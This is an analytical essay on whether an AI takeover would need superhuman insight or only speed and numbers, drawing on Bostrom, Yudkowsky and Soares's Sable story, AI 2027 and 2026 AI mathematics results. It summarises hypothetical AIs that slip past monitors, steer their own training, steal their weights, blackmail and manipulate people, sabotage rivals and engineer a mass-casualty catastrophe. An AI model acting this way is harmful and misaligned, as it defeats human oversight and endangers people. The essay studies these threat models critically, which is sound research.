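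A 2018 essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most of what human minds do, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. An AI that is intelligent in the first sense would have all six superpowers, but there may be no single ability it could improve to strengthen them all. Rapid self-improvement makes more sense if intelligence is a single quantity, but a high score doesn't guarantee skill at persuading people. One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will be superhuman in some fields and make surprising errors in others. An AI would therefore need superhuman ability at the difficult steps of its takeover plan, which high general intelligence may not provide.

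### Yudkowsky's molecular machines

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* describes a hypothetical AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in about 31 seconds. Yudkowsky suggests that human hands and factories would be too slow for such an AI, so it would try to replace them with molecular machines, which are built atom by atom and work very quickly because they are so small. The AI would need people only at the start, when ordinary suppliers would make the first parts and an unwitting helper would assemble them. Each generation of machines would then build a better generation.

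Yudkowsky told much the same story in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), calling it his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill everyone. He meant that a cleverer mind would think of something better. The 2008 version relies heavily on speed, but in 2022 he emphasized quality, saying that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than we need.

One difficult step in the 2008 version required the AI to predict the shapes of proteins, a famous unsolved problem at the time. AlphaFold, which can do only that, has since largely solved it, so the step did not need a superintelligence. Someone deciding in 2008 which steps needed a superhuman mind would probably have included it.

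### The argument in three premises

Without the molecular machines, the argument for quality comes down to three claims:

1. Some strategies are beyond any number of human-level minds in the time available.
2. A mind of higher quality would find at least one of them.
3. Humans could not prepare for it, because they could not foresee it.

If all three are true, hiring more guards or running more human-level AIs would not save us. The argument also assumes that the strategy would work with the resources the AI has. An AI that thought of a device but could not build it would be no threat.

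### What Sable actually does

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarises the story chapter by chapter. Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the company's monitors no longer recognise dangerous thoughts. Sable realises that it could achieve more if it escaped, but it cannot leave directly. Instead, it solves some of the problems while repeating certain thoughts, knowing that Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce those thoughts.

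When Galvanic sells access to Sable, the copies inside large companies begin to work together. They steal the model's file and obtain 2,000 chips through theft, fraud or blackmail. Sable is not clever enough to make itself smarter without changing its own goals, so it tampers with a smaller model, Sable-mini, which Galvanic releases to the public. Over five months the copies earn money, befriend lonely people, influence lobbyists and sabotage rival AI companies.

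Sable then engineers a worldwide catastrophe. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, the survivors depend on Sable-mini for help, and robots replace the dead workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It quickly becomes superintelligent and develops molecular machines in about a week.

| Step | What Sable relies on | Does it need insight beyond humans? |
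|---|---|---|
| Slipping past the monitors | A way of thinking they were not designed for | No, it only has to think differently |
| Passing its plan to later versions | A trick with its own training | Possibly |
| Stealing its file and chips | Hacking, fraud, spies | No |
| Gaining money and influence | Very many copies doing ordinary work and ordinary scams | No |
| Sabotaging rivals | Spoiled training runs, scandals, faulty chips | Only, perhaps, to keep it hidden |
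| The catastrophe | A specialist model that Sable builds for one field | Probably, in that field |
| Redesigning itself | Three years of progress in understanding AI | Possibly, though many good researchers might do it |
| Molecular machines in a week | Superintelligence | Yes, at that pace |

The decisive step is the catastrophe, because people could not recover control after it. Sable becomes superintelligent only after humans have lost. Until then, it needs many competent copies and one narrow model that is better than human experts. It even fails to reach some military laboratories because they have no outside network connection, an obstacle that a far superior mind might have found a way round. The clearest sign of its brilliance is that it could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but held the proof back to avoid attention.

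Most of the apparent leap in quality during Sable's overnight run comes from the number of chips. AI in Context, a video channel that adapted the story, quotes the book's figures in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each chip produces 100 vectors (the lists of numbers that Sable uses instead of words) per second, and together the chips produce over a trillion during the run. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words. By the same conversion, each chip does 30 days of human thinking, and the remaining factor of 200,000 comes from running the chips in parallel.

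Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable an advantage over an ordinary crowd, since its chips work like "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". In AI in Context's version, Sable instead consists of separate copies that reason in text, as current models do, and the takeover still happens. The channel comments that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

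Yudkowsky and Soares chose this slow route deliberately. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and the story could have gone straight to superintelligence, but they feared readers would find that less plausible. Another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, presents the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same end. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the technologies in the final chapter speculative, but think it an "easier call" that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits. The story therefore illustrates a takeover that needs rather little superhuman insight, although the book's argument is about minds with a great deal of it.

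### Chimpanzees and chess

People usually support the three premises with an analogy to animals. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), an audio version of the blogger Scott Alexander's essays, describes a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and feels safe from humans, but could never have predicted arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People who call a superintelligence's plans physically impossible may be making the same mistake.

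No human could build a helicopter alone, though. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, compares two imaginary people in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Alice is a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average person in twenty-first-century America who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Grace argues that Bob is more powerful because people have shared and accumulated discoveries over thousands of years. She adds that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

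The chimpanzee in the tree has therefore lost to a very large and old collective. But numbers can't be the whole explanation, because a million chimpanzees would not invent the ladder. Chimpanzees pass on very little of what they learn, whereas human minds are good enough to build on each other's discoveries. Once our ancestors had that ability, numbers and time could account for most later progress. The analogy supports the case for quality only if there is another such threshold above us, and the chimpanzee's situation doesn't show whether there is.

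There may still be problems that only the best mind can solve. Grace imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve grade 9 but nobody can solve grade 10, then humanity as a whole cannot solve grade 10, and an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass all of humanity combined. The same would be true of a plan that depends on one hard insight, so evidence of superhuman insight in mathematics matters here. Most large engineering projects, however, depend on thousands of smaller insights.

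Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to answer people who object to details of their story. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but they write that predicting you will lose to it is "an easy call". The analogy is a good answer to the complaint that Sable's exact route is unlikely. It is weaker as evidence that the AI would win, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen will normally beat the program. An escaped AI would start with far less than its opponents, who own the factories, power stations and armies and can change the rules.

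Stockfish doesn't clearly illustrate quality either, since much of its strength comes from examining millions of positions a second. If it examines ten million a second, a person checking one per second would need nearly four months to match one second of its search. Nobody can play that way, so in practice the difference in speed amounts to a difference in quality.

### Can humans understand anything that can be understood?

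In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch denies that superhuman minds could differ from ours in kind. He calls humans "universal explainers" who can explain anything that can be explained. Other minds might be faster or remember more, but we can make up the difference with paper and computers. He regards the claim that only superhumans could understand some part of the world as an appeal to the supernatural. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his book, concludes that there is no qualitative difference between an AI and a human being.

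One participant objects that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. As a small child, he says, he could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols and so carried out any computation, with no idea why he was doing it. Another reply is that we cannot check whether we are universal explainers, because we cannot think of what we are unable to think of. Both objections are fair, but they show only that Deutsch might be wrong.

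Deutsch's claim matters less for a takeover than it seems, because it is about what people can eventually understand, and defenders have only a few months or years. If a better mind finds in a week a strategy that human scientists would have found in 30 years, the humans may understand it perfectly well afterwards, but they have still lost. His view does imply that speed could replace quality. A human-level mind would have to think about 1,600 times faster than a person to find the same strategy in a week. At 100 times human speed, roughly the limit for small language models on ordinary chips, it would need about three and a half months. A better mind might therefore be easier to build than one that is fast enough.

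If Deutsch is right, a single unforeseen invention gives only a temporary lead, and the AI has to win before people catch up. A chimpanzee learns very little from watching a helicopter, but human engineers who saw an unfamiliar machine could study it, defend against it and perhaps copy it.

### Can thinking replace tests?

Many critics doubt that the molecular machines are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, that nature is already full of them. A protein called kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside our cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. Evolution could only make small changes to earlier designs and settled on proteins, which are held together by rather weak forces, but an engineer could use stronger materials.

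They also cite a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust one two-hundredth of an inch wide. By the figures on the page, a modern memory card's storage element is nearly five times as wide as that speck and holds 1/57 as much, so it is about 6,000 times less dense if both are cubes. Feynman was probably right about what physics allows, but one of the world's largest industries has not reached that density in more than 60 years of work. Knowing that a machine is possible is therefore little help in estimating how long it will take to build.

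In the essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale is sceptical about the stiff, diamond-like machines in Yudkowsky's accounts. Simulation can replace only some of the laboratory work. The computing needed for one of the most accurate standard methods grows with the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so an AI using it with ten million times more computing power could simulate molecules only ten times larger. A better mind might find a method that needs less computing, but this would be a separate discovery that it would also have to test.

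A related objection is that the AI would lack data, since reasoning cannot supply measurements that nobody has made. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait. But they argue that thought can often replace experiments, because earlier observations may already contain the answer. Their main example is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers did not confirm it with new observations until 1919, but careful thinkers already had good reason to believe it because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Luuk's ceiling on the gain from choosing better tests would not apply to an AI that could skip the tests.

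But Einstein could use the work of generations of astronomers, who had measured Mercury's orbit precisely enough to reveal the oddity. Without their measurements, even a better mind than his would have had much less evidence. Whether existing measurements are enough to design a first molecular machine is unknown, and the answer may differ for each part of the machine.

They also suggest building a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this with the first GPS satellites, which were programmed to run their clocks with or without Einstein's correction. This is easy with one uncertainty, but ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties would give 1,024 combinations to allow for. An AI could build many versions at once, but it would need materials and laboratory space, which would make it easier to notice.

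Their other examples rely less on quality than they might appear to. They imagine a civilisation of copies of Steve Jobs, Marie Curie and John von Neumann running at 10,000 times our speed, which would notice that experiments were holding it back and work on faster ones. Such a civilisation would be very fast and numerous, but its minds would be no better than those some humans have had. They also point to the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept improving their methods and finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule, about 1.15 times as fast as planned.

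Waiting would matter much less once the first molecular machines existed, because experiments at that scale can be very quick. In the book, Sable runs many of them in parallel, and its factories may double in number every hour. At that rate, one gram of machinery could become about 17 tonnes in a day, given enough material and energy. The slow part is building the first generation in human laboratories at human speed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes estimating such delays by choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and how fast they run, and working out how long they would take. The single week in the Sable story was not estimated this way.

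### What only quality could do

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that a takeover may not need technology humans could not foresee. Karnofsky's AIs and most of Sable's campaign rely on hacking, money, deception and helpers, all of which humans understand. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, because they argue that a superintelligence would be enough to defeat us, which leaves open whether weaker AIs could too. But if ordinary means are enough, keeping AIs below some level of intelligence would not make us safe. If they are not enough, much depends on the untested claim that a better mind would find other means. Lawfare's review of the book treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question.

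Winning by means that nobody foresaw, especially from a small base, is harder with speed or numbers than with a better mind. Sable's stolen chips are 1% of those in its overnight test, though it also runs on its customers' computers. A much better mind might need neither the customers nor a large population of helpers, so it would leave fewer traces. Limits on an AI's access to chips, money and laboratories also work against plans that nobody has imagined, if those plans need them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that much better computer security could make it harder for an AI to hide.

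A large population of AIs can persuade by trying millions of people and keeping the few who agree, as scammers do. But if the AIs need to persuade one particular guard or head of state, they may get only one attempt. There may be a limit to how well any mind can do this. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that parts of human behaviour may be chaotic, meaning that tiny uncertainties grow until prediction fails. In a pinball machine, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision, so measuring it a million times more precisely lets you predict only eight or nine more collisions.

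*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same reasoning would seem to rule out human planning, which plainly works, and that people can often control what they cannot predict. For example, a rapidly vibrating support will hold an otherwise unpredictable double pendulum upright. Similarly, a good persuader watches how the other person reacts and adjusts. Chaos is therefore a weak defence against an AI that talks to someone every day, but a stronger one against a plan that depends on predicting a stranger's response months ahead.

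Keeping a plan secret for a long time may depend on quality most of all, because adding copies makes secrecy harder. If 100,000 copies keep a plan secret for five months, they work 15 million days in total. To have even a 50% chance of no slips, each copy could give the plan away on no more than about one day in 22 million. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were nowhere near this careful. A mind that knew what every inspector would look for might manage with fewer copies and fewer mistakes. But a slip matters only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so in June 2026.

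## The mathematical results of 2026: better thinking or more of it

The case for a better mind depends on there being problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve in time. Mathematics is a good place to look for such problems because it doesn't require waiting for experiments, and computers can check many of the answers. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The companies running these systems sometimes used thousands of copies at once, so it isn't obvious how much of the success came from better thinking rather than more of it.

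### A test for quality

Suppose a strong model solves a problem and a weaker one fails. Someone could let the weaker model think ten or a hundred times as long, or run a hundred copies of it and keep any answer that passes the check. If the weaker model eventually gets the same result, the strong model's advantage was quantity, and the extra compute measures how large it was. If the weaker model's success rate levels off below the strong model's, the rest of the advantage is quality.

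A flat curve doesn't prove that more attempts would never work, though. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts. A model with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly fail all 60 but would probably succeed at least once in a few million. The test therefore shows only whether quantity can replace quality at a budget someone could afford. That is enough for judging a takeover, and it fits Bostrom's definition, which is about what humans cannot do in practice.

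The same method can separate the effect of speed from the effect of having more copies. If one long run beats many short ones that use the same total number of tokens, the problem needs a chain of thought that copies cannot divide among themselves.

### What extra thinking was worth in Go and Hex

Researchers first measured this trade in board games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017, normally combines a neural network that suggests moves and judges positions with a search through thousands of possible continuations. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated the program with and without search on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for each one lost. The network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.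 With five seconds of search per move, the program scored 5,185.

Based on Elo ratings, the version that searched would win about 200,000 games for each one it lost to the network alone, though Elo is unreliable over such a large gap. Both versions had learned exactly the same things about Go, so the whole difference came from more thinking.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength. A program with a hundredth of the training could therefore keep up by using about 225 times as much compute per move. By the test above, better training gave the Hex programs an advantage in quantity, since a less trained program could make up for it with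 more compute during play.

In board games, more search can substitute for better thinking unusually well. A program can simulate any line of play perfectly, and enough search can solve any game with finitely many positions.

### The same trade in language models

Extra thinking can also substitute for training in language models, but only up to a point. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on competition mathematics problems. On easier questions, a model given extra thinking could beat one about 14 times larger. On the hardest questions, extra thinking helped very little, and more training was the better use of compute.

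OpenAI's o3 showed diminishing returns as well. Using 172 times as much compute on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles raised its score by only about 12 percentage points, or about five for each tenfold increase. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice in 2025, once in ChatGPT and once through Epoch's testing software. It solved six problems each time and eight different problems across the two runs.

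Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many problems GPT-5 Pro could solve. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method works here. Four of the six problems the model solved in its second run were also among the six it solved in its first, which suggests a total of about 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. The true number is probably higher, since the model would solve some problems only rarely, but many more runs would probably have left most of the 48 unsolved. Newer models have done far better on these problems.

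A clean exchange rate like Jones's is harder to get for the leading language models because developers rarely disclose their training compute.

### 68 open problems with a fixed budget

Most reports of AI solving open problems in 2026 came from the companies that make the models, and the companies seldom disclosed how often the models had failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such successes as "a numerator without a denominator", and sets out to supply the denominator. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 652 problems that were still unsolved, Bloom picked 68 he considered especially important and difficult.

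Each model had to prove or disprove a statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. It got one attempt per problem and could spend up to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems, for over $220,000 in total.

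| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | n/a |

Problem 1 gives an idea of how hard the problems were. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 0.5 × 2^n, and by 2026 mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2^n. Erdős believed that the largest number could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, and he called this "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as you like.

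More spending clearly helped at the margin. Problems 548 and 571 each took three attempts to produce one solution, and problem 1 cost more than the official budget. Copies of the same model also didn't always use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three.

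But the returns fell off steeply after that. If Astra had a 2% chance of success on each attempt at the other 56 problems, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all 172 attempts failed. A few of these problems may still be within its reach, since a problem it has a one-in-three chance of solving would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time.

### Was Astra better, or did it just get more tokens?

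GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so with $300 Sol could use roughly 2 to 13 times as many tokens on problem 74 as Astra needed in each of its six successes. Sol used the full budget without finding a proof. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that Astra's advantage on this problem was more than a few extra hours of work. Testing whether more tokens could close the gap at all would require giving Sol $3,000 or $30,000 for the problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom report no such run.

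A better model then overtook Astra. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release that OpenAI made that month using an unnamed internal model. At least 12 of the 17 were not among the five Astra had solved. Adamczewski and Bloom had completed at least two attempts with Astra on all but seven of the problems it failed to solve, so Astra had failed repeatedly on at least five of the 12.

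This looks like a difference in quality, but the two models did not face the same task. Astra had to write each proof in Lean within the budget, which can take far more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI result whose 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite. Some of Astra's 172 failures may have been correct ideas that it could not write out within the budget.

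### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smoothly moving fluid that obeys these equations can reach infinite speed at some point, an event called a singularity or "blow-up". The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blow-up can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

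OpenAI used a group of about 10,000 agents running an internal model that it calls "significantly more capable" than Astra. They found the proof after 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Each agent averaged no more than about 41 tokens per second, which is an ordinary speed. One copy at that speed would have needed about a century to write as many tokens.

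At the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on software tasks, 130 billion tokens correspond to 16,000 to 160,000 days of human work, or what 14 to 140 people would do in five years. That is not obviously more than mathematicians had already put into the problem. The conversion is very rough because it is based on software work, not mathematics. Still, the agents may have succeeded largely by fitting a research community's effort into four days.

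Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents also relied heavily on a method by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method adds up infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow to produce a blow-up. When they combined the layers, the outside force stopped being smooth, and the remaining step was to fix this.

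OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and about 100 agents solved a related problem, for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems, showed them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. They switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

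OpenAI has not reported tests that would help separate the effect of the model's quality from that of the number of agents, such as giving 10,000 copies of Astra the same prompts and the same 88 hours, or giving the new model only 100 agents. The experience of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, hints that quality mattered. They were working on similar problems with various AI models, and Buckmaster said that progress had been slow for most of a year, until they had a verified proof of a related result in August. Newer models probably helped, though the pair had also had a year to develop their approach.

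A later result points towards more thinking rather than better thinking. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that with "ten Balabans" this would have been done by the 1990s. If he is right, the field needed more people like Balaban rather than better ones. Witten sees no comparable work to start from on the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

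### 722 manuscripts and how far anyone has checked them

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. If that figure is accurate, most of these results needed far fewer than 10,000 agents.

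OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative says about half the results were published without full verification. The mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release have not endorsed the findings.

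Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, so people still have to check that this statement is the right one and that the written paper matches the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found in October that the Navier–Stokes code and paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

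As of December, the Navier–Stokes result is probably correct but has not won a prize. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* notes that the Clay rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the money. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the Yang–Mills proof after checking that its Lean code matched the problem, but they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

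On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the proof the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up without any outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team had checked that claim.

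### Is this the insight a takeover would need?

Some of these results may have needed less insight than their fame suggests. In August OpenAI published ten results by Astra and said the tokens needed to find them would cost about $2,000 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A model that has read most of the literature and can try thousands of such changes would find many that work, and its advantage would come more from broad knowledge and many attempts than from deeper thinking.

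The Riemann proof is harder to explain this way. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced me", supplying steps he could not yet fully explain. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, could have proved the same theorem but kept it to itself. Claude's help with the proof is little evidence of whether it could manage the steps of a takeover that may need superhuman insight.

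The main reason is that mathematical answers can be checked reliably with very little effort. Astra could fail twice on problem 548, succeed once and still count as having solved it. Somebody planning to deceive a government would not know which of three plans was the good one, and trying a bad one might expose the other two. A takeover attempt therefore needs a much higher success rate than mathematics, where a failure only wastes compute.

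Automatic checking also makes it easier to train a model on proofs, because a developer can let the model attempt millions of problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Developers have few historical examples of people seizing power, and they can't rerun one with a different choice. A mathematician also knows the rules and has no opponent, while a strategist has to guess what other people know and how they will react.

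Ability doesn't carry over perfectly even between two technical subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra the highest score yet on its mathematics index but ranks it behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

However, parts of a takeover do resemble mathematics, because an AI can check its own results. It can test an attack on its own copy of a program before using it, and it can measure whether a new algorithm runs faster. In such work, thousands of copies of the AI can fail unseen until one succeeds, and any advantage in the quality of its thinking would show up quickly.

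Persuasion lies somewhere in between. A company with millions of users can score ordinary conversations by whether people changed their minds or bought something, so a model could become very good at everyday persuasion. But there are few records of anyone persuading a general to join a coup, and an AI could not practise on the general it needed to persuade.

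## AI 2027: how numbers and speed are meant to produce better minds

Even if a weaker AI can't match a better one by thinking for longer, it may be able to use the extra thinking to build the better one. Superintelligence arrives this way in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to do the research for the next. By the end of 2027 it has an AI far better than any human at every mental task, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

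Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. A story this detailed will almost certainly get some details wrong, so its mechanism deserves more attention than its dates.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

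The last column of the table gives the factor by which OpenBrain improves its algorithms faster with AI than it would without.

| Model | Date in the story | Copies | Thinking speed | Speed-up of algorithm research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 1.5×, later 2× |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | Not stated | 3× |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30× human | 4× |
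| Agent-3, after more training | June 2027 | 250,000 | Not stated | 10×, then 25× by August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50× human | 50× |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | 100× to 200× human | About 2,000× by December |

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the story, gives the figure of 2,000. The speed-ups apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more chips, which AI does not speed up in the story. So Agent-3's fourfold gain only roughly doubles the overall pace.

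### Why 200,000 fast copies only quadruple the pace

The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 coders, each as good as the best human and 30 times as fast, so they write as much code as 1.5 million top programmers would. OpenBrain is about the size of a 3,000-person technology company, so even if everyone there already wrote code, its coding workforce would have grown 500-fold, or about nine doublings. If that growth makes research four times as fast, each doubling speeds it up by only about 17%.

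Much of the loss comes from the parts of research that aren't coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into two parts: choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and carrying the experiments out. They guess that a superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast. But experiments would still take as long to run, and people would still need to discuss what the results meant. They estimate a total speedup of 5 times, slightly above the 4 times in the story.

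By the bottleneck formula, faster coding alone would produce a fivefold gain only if coding took up 81% of the time, which seems high. AI 2027 also expects fast coders to help companies use their chips better. Companies run several projects at once partly so that one team's experiments can use the chips while another team writes code. If code took almost no time to write, the chips could go to the most promising projects.

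The AI researchers also compete with their own experiments for chips. In AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, another supplement, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% in the first quarter to 35% in the last. OpenBrain could run several times as many copies, but the forecast keeps the 6% fixed because more AI researchers would leave too little compute for experiments, and the extra copies would have little to do.

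Within that 6%, the company has to choose between running many copies and running fewer, faster ones. The forecast's example is 1,000 specialised chips, of a kind it predicts for 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output to about a fifteenth.

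For early 2027, the forecast is 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second. It has somewhat more copies than the story but a lower average thinking speed for 2027, around 20 times human speed. Reaching 230 tokens per second depends heavily on the new chips, since Erdil's model gives a top speed of only 56 tokens per second for GPT-4, a much smaller model, on H100s.

A bigger workforce also gets less out of each member when the number of chips stays the same. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) measures this with a ratio of compute to labour. If AIs do a share f of the research, the labour of the human staff, L, counts as L/(1 − f). When AIs do 99% of the work, labour is 100 times as large, and each unit of it has a hundredth of the compute. Researchers with so little compute have to run smaller experiments or wait their turn, and some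 will repeat what others have done. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack already repeated each other's work. Copies of one model may be especially prone to this, because they are likely to draw the same idea from the same results.

### How more thinking becomes better thinking

One way OpenBrain turns quantity into quality is a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first lets a model think for much longer than usual, or runs many copies on the same problem and keeps the best answers. This takes far more computation than an ordinary answer but produces a better one. OpenBrain then trains a new model to give answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that AlphaGo learned Go this way, with search finding strong moves and training teaching the network to choose them.

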